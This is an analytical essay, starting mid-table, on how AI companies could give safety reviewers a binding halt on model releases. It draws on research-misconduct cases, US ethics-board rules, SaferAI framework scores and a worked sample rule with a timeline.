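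| Bard, 2023 | Google | Senior leaders, who may have seen only an edited version | No | None | No reported penalty | Limited launch |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Executives | Only after the launch | None | No reported penalty | Launch, then withdrawal within days |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | In part | An outside review, if the Trust requests one | No reported penalty | A more reassuring public version |

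Only Thereza Imanishi-Kari's case began with a finding by reviewers the institution had not chosen, and an appeals board overturned that finding. Bell Labs and Dartmouth picked their own reviewers and still accepted their findings. The cases can help show what a particular safeguard would have changed, but not how often leaders override findings.

### What each feature would have stopped

Independence would have helped most at Rochester and Copenhagen, where the universities controlled what reviewers examined. At Rochester, an outside body would have had less reason to clear Ranga Dias without interviewing his students. In Copenhagen, it could have asked for Milena Penkowa's laboratory records in 2003. Karolinska's investigator was independent, but the official who rejected his finding was not, so anyone who can overrule the reviewers must be independent too. Independence would not have helped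 with GPT-4 in India, where the reviewers reportedly never received the model. Independent reviewers can also be wrong, as they were in Imanishi-Kari's case.

Publication might have stopped a Google manager from changing the Bard assessment, or at least made her explain the changes. Readers of Anthropic's August report would also have learned how close the company was to its warning threshold. But Karolinska published the finding against Paolo Macchiarini, and the vice-chancellor rejected it anyway. A duty to publish adverse findings would have made no difference at Rochester, because the early inquiries produced none. A university also has to publish what the reviewers examined and whom they interviewed, so that readers can see when an inquiry was narrow.

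An appeal could have reversed the clearance at Karolinska if the four doctors had been allowed to bring one. Google's reviewers could have appealed too, provided they knew about the edits. An appeal would have come too late for the GPT-4o update unless OpenAI had delayed the launch.

Protection from retaliation would rarely have stopped an override by itself. Rochester's students spoke up, but officials paid little attention, and OpenAI's testers said the GPT-4o update felt wrong. Protection matters more for later cases, because people who see a whistleblower punished, as Karl-Henrik Grinnemo was at Karolinska, may keep quiet.

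OpenAI could have had all four features and still launched the GPT-4o update, since executives were free to decide that good user ratings outweighed the testers' unease. A binding review must therefore also halt the launch until someone resolves the doubt. It also can't let the people who want to launch a model decide whether the model needs a review.

### A veto that works in one direction

American universities already have a rule of this kind for experiments on people. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), must approve a study before it starts. The rule, 45 CFR 46.112, is part of a set of federal protections known as the Common Rule. It lets university officials reject a study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB" (HHS, *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

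A study therefore needs approval from both the board and the officials, so a president can be stricter than the board but not more lenient. In a misconduct case, by contrast, the same president can reject the committee's conclusion whether or not it found misconduct.

HHS requires a review board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may only answer questions. A board that rejects a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. The board can also suspend a study after unexpected serious harm, and must promptly report the suspension to the federal agency concerned. Its minutes must record the votes and summarise any disputes, and federal officials can inspect them.

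Boards seldom use their veto. The AAUP, an association of American professors, cites an older study for the National Institutes of Health in which boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20 per cent as submitted. Researchers change their plans because they can't start without approval. Zico Kolter described a similar pattern at OpenAI, where his committee's requests for more information delayed models more often than its formal requests did.

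An AI company could not copy the rule unchanged. HHS tells ethics boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, but many of the dangers of a new model come from what people do with it after release. The company's reviewers would need to be allowed to consider those dangers.

### Weaknesses of ethics boards

A veto does little if the people who hold it don't want to use it. For *Members of the Same Club* (2011), Klitzman interviewed 46 board leaders, administrators and members at 34 institutions. One co-chair said a meeting with a researcher had felt like a "locker room" and wondered whether friendship affected the board's ability to protect people. Klitzman didn't observe meetings, so he could not measure how often loyalty changed a decision.

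Some review board members also have financial ties to industry. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure*, a case study of environmental research, cites a survey of 893 members at 100 academic institutions, in which 36 per cent had at least one relationship with industry in the previous year. Members had disclosed only two-thirds of these relationships to their boards.

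Officials can also use their veto to protect the institution from embarrassment. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a proposal to study whether a university's lower-paid employees had the same access to health care as its better-paid ones. The president blocked it, citing the confidentiality of health records. That may have been a real concern, but the answer could also have embarrassed the university. An AI company should therefore let executives stop a release but not a safety test.

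Applicants who choose their own reviewers can also seek out lenient ones. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, invented a medical device company, forged a researcher's credentials and sent a risky surgical study to three independent boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reported that one board approved the study unanimously and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators had picked boards with light paperwork, so one approval in three doesn't show how often boards in general would approve such a study. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that the board that approved the study later closed.

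The investigators also set up a fake board, which advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a surgical study to review.

IFP, a think tank, nevertheless wants researchers to be free to choose among accredited outside boards. It argues that a university's own board answers to the university's leaders and that powerful researchers can pressure it. Its main example is Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who died in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, and the university depended on that company for research money. This is a good argument for outside boards, but researchers don't have to be the ones who choose them. A public body could assign a board to each study.

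Even a board with a formal veto can fail if leaders don't support it. In 2015, outside reviewers at the University of Minnesota found widespread doubt about leaders' commitment to protecting research subjects, according to MPR News' *U of M policies protecting human research subjects are weak* (2015). Staff said a few psychiatry researchers had created a "culture of fear". The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor later cited an outside panel's finding of significant problems with the university's core protections, including its ethics board.

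Federal oversight is thin. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. One of the two agencies that oversee them aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year, while the other averaged 133 inspections. Neither had assessed how well the boards protect people, and it is still unknown how much harm their well-established veto prevents. Experts have since discussed ways to measure this, but HHS has not introduced any. In December 2025, HHS said staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections.

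*Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* points out that researchers also have no standard way to challenge a rejection. An AI company that copied the veto would need to add a way to appeal it.

### What AI companies have promised

The nonprofit SaferAI examined how far companies' published safety frameworks provide for this kind of oversight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest standard. One researcher first scored governance and another scored the remaining subjects, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

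Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The median was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent on governance alone. A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the 12 would have scored 75 per cent, so most could improve a lot by copying one another.

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Outside audit | Protection for staff who speak up |
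| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 75% |

Of the 12 companies scored, only OpenAI and South Korea's Naver got above 25 per cent for a board risk committee. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and all 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

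The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. OpenAI earned 90 per cent because its framework lets a board committee review decisions and lets the board reverse them. The score doesn't reflect how many of OpenAI's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which is a reason for some caution about G42's high marks.

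Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of three oversight councils with a vague reference to an "appropriate governance function". Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. OpenAI's score does not cover its second, more loosely worded framework.

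### What internal audit could add

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Most large listed companies and banks have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks at AI companies cover governance or compliance with safety frameworks as a whole.

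Audits can work at three levels. A model audit checks whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound. A system audit checks whether controls such as access limits and monitoring work in practice. A governance audit checks whether the right people made a decision with the right information. Governance audits cost the least and disrupt releases the least. They also cover the approvals a release needs and the rules for overriding them, which are the controls that matter most here. But a company can document its procedures well and still have poor safeguards. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet left known weaknesses unrepaired.

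Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. Staff auditors know the company and can see sensitive material, while outsiders make the results more credible. The usual yearly audit would often be out of date at an AI company, so they also suggest rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or an unapproved release.

An audit of this kind might have found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without a review, but only after the fact and only if the auditors had access to Microsoft's records. Six weeks is also too long to wait in most disputes over a launch date. Auditors are better placed to check whether a company follows its release rule than to decide whether it should release a particular model.

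### A sample rule

A company could combine the ethics boards' one-way veto with an appeal in a rule like this. The time limits are only illustrative.

1. Trigger: Every new model, and every update that changes a model's behaviour, goes to the safety reviewers before anyone outside the company uses it. This includes partners' tests. Only the release panel may grant an exemption, in writing.
2. Halt: The company may not release the model until the reviewers confirm in writing that it is below every danger threshold or that the required safeguards work. An unfinished review counts as a halt.
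3. Lifting the halt: Only the release panel may lift a halt. Its three members do not work for the company or own its shares. An outside body appoints them for fixed terms, and executives cannot remove them. Executives may still hold back a model that the reviewers have cleared.
4. Deadline: The panel hears both sides and decides within 14 days of a challenge. If it misses the deadline, the halt continues and the outside body appoints a substitute panel, which has seven days.
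5. Appeal: Executives or reviewers may appeal within three days to a retired judge and two technical experts, none of whom the company chooses. They may order new tests and must rule within 21 days. The panel's decision stands in the meantime.
6. Published reasons: Within seven days of the final ruling, the company publishes the reviewers' original finding, the votes and the reasons. It may remove dangerous details but must show the full text to a public authority.
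7. Protection: For two years after a finding, the company may not dismiss, demote or reassign a reviewer, or anyone who gave evidence, without the panel's consent.
8. Changes: Any change that weakens the rule needs the panel's consent and does not apply to a model already under review.

Suppose a model crosses the company's threshold if it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help in more than 10 per cent of attempts. The reviewers test a new model three days before its launch.

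| Day | What happens | Effect on the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The reviewers report five successes in 20 attempts. | The launch stops. |
| 3 | The chief executive objects that someone had left a working password on the test network. | The halt continues. |
| 10 | The reviewers remove the password and repeat the test. The model succeeds four times in 20. | The halt continues. |
| 15 | The panel upholds the finding but sees little danger in letting vetted security teams use the model. | Those teams get access. |
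| 18 | The chief executive appeals, arguing that 20 attempts are too few. | The general launch stays on hold. |
| 32 | The appeal body has ordered a larger test, in which the model succeeds 19 times in 100. It upholds the finding. | The general launch waits for better safeguards. |
| 39 | The company publishes the finding, the votes and the reasons. | No change |

The objection about the password was reasonable, and the reviewers could answer it with a new test. Karolinska's investigator had no chance to answer objections before the vice-chancellor rejected his finding.

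The chief executive also had a reasonable objection to the sample of 20 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of exactly 10 per cent would succeed at least four times in 20 about 13 per cent of the time. It would succeed at least 19 times in 100 about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the larger test made the finding much stronger. If the model had succeeded eight times in 100, the appeal body should have lifted the halt, and the company would have lost about a month to a false alarm.

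The rule covers only releases, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Dangerous internal tests need a separate rule, such as OpenAI's new policy of pausing after an unexplained security alert.

### Objections to binding force

Reviewers may soften a finding if they know it will stop a launch. An evaluator whose report could cost the company millions and disappoint hundreds of colleagues has a reason to write "some concerns" instead of "unsafe". The loyalty that Klitzman found on ethics boards makes this plausible, though his interviews don't test it. A company can make softening harder by setting thresholds before the tests begin and asking reviewers to report results as numbers. Pressure can also make reviewers too cautious. IFP argues that this happened to ethics boards because universities feared losing federal money.

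False alarms can do serious harm. IFP describes a rare-disease study of stored tissue samples that took two and a half years to get approval, mostly because of bureaucracy. It also cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments, caused several thousand deaths.

A halt is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the probability that the reviewers are right, *H* is the harm the halt would then prevent, and *D* is the cost of the delay. If the delay would cost $100 million and the harm would be $10 billion, the reviewers need only a little more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. But the company bears much of *D*, while other people would suffer most of *H*, so an executive who thinks only of the company will want far more certainty. When a delayed product would have saved lives, *D* is much larger, and a halt needs stronger evidence. The deadlines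 and the option of a limited release are meant to keep *D* small.

One legal objection is that directors are responsible for running the company and can't hand that duty to a panel. But companies regularly sign contracts that limit what their directors may do, and universities accept the ethics boards' veto as a condition of federal research money. OpenAI has agreed to a contract of this kind with its parent foundation, but the safety committee that benefits from it consists of the foundation's directors. A panel of complete outsiders would go further, and a court might treat it differently. A law requiring such panels would remove most of the doubt.

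Rivals may also refuse to wait, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. The sample rule requires much less than an open-ended pause. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and the launch dispute took 32 days to resolve. But a company that has to add safeguards could fall much further behind, and halting its release does little to protect the public if a competitor releases a similar model that week.

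Some companies already allow for this by judging a model's risk against what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can then fall across the industry, because each company that lowers its own also lowers the baseline for the rest. It would be better to bind all competitors to the same rules. The Common Rule does this for universities. It applies to every institution that takes the same federal money, so universities don't lose researchers to a rival with no ethics board.

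Finally, leaders who can't reject a finding can still understaff the review team or replace its members. A halt by default gives them a reason not to understaff it, because a company with too few reviewers has to wait longer to release its models. Replacing reviewers with more compliant people is a greater danger. The sample rule protects reviewers for two years after a finding, but executives would still hire the next ones, so the panel needs the power to order outside tests. Even then, the panel would be in a weak position if employees sided with the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman.
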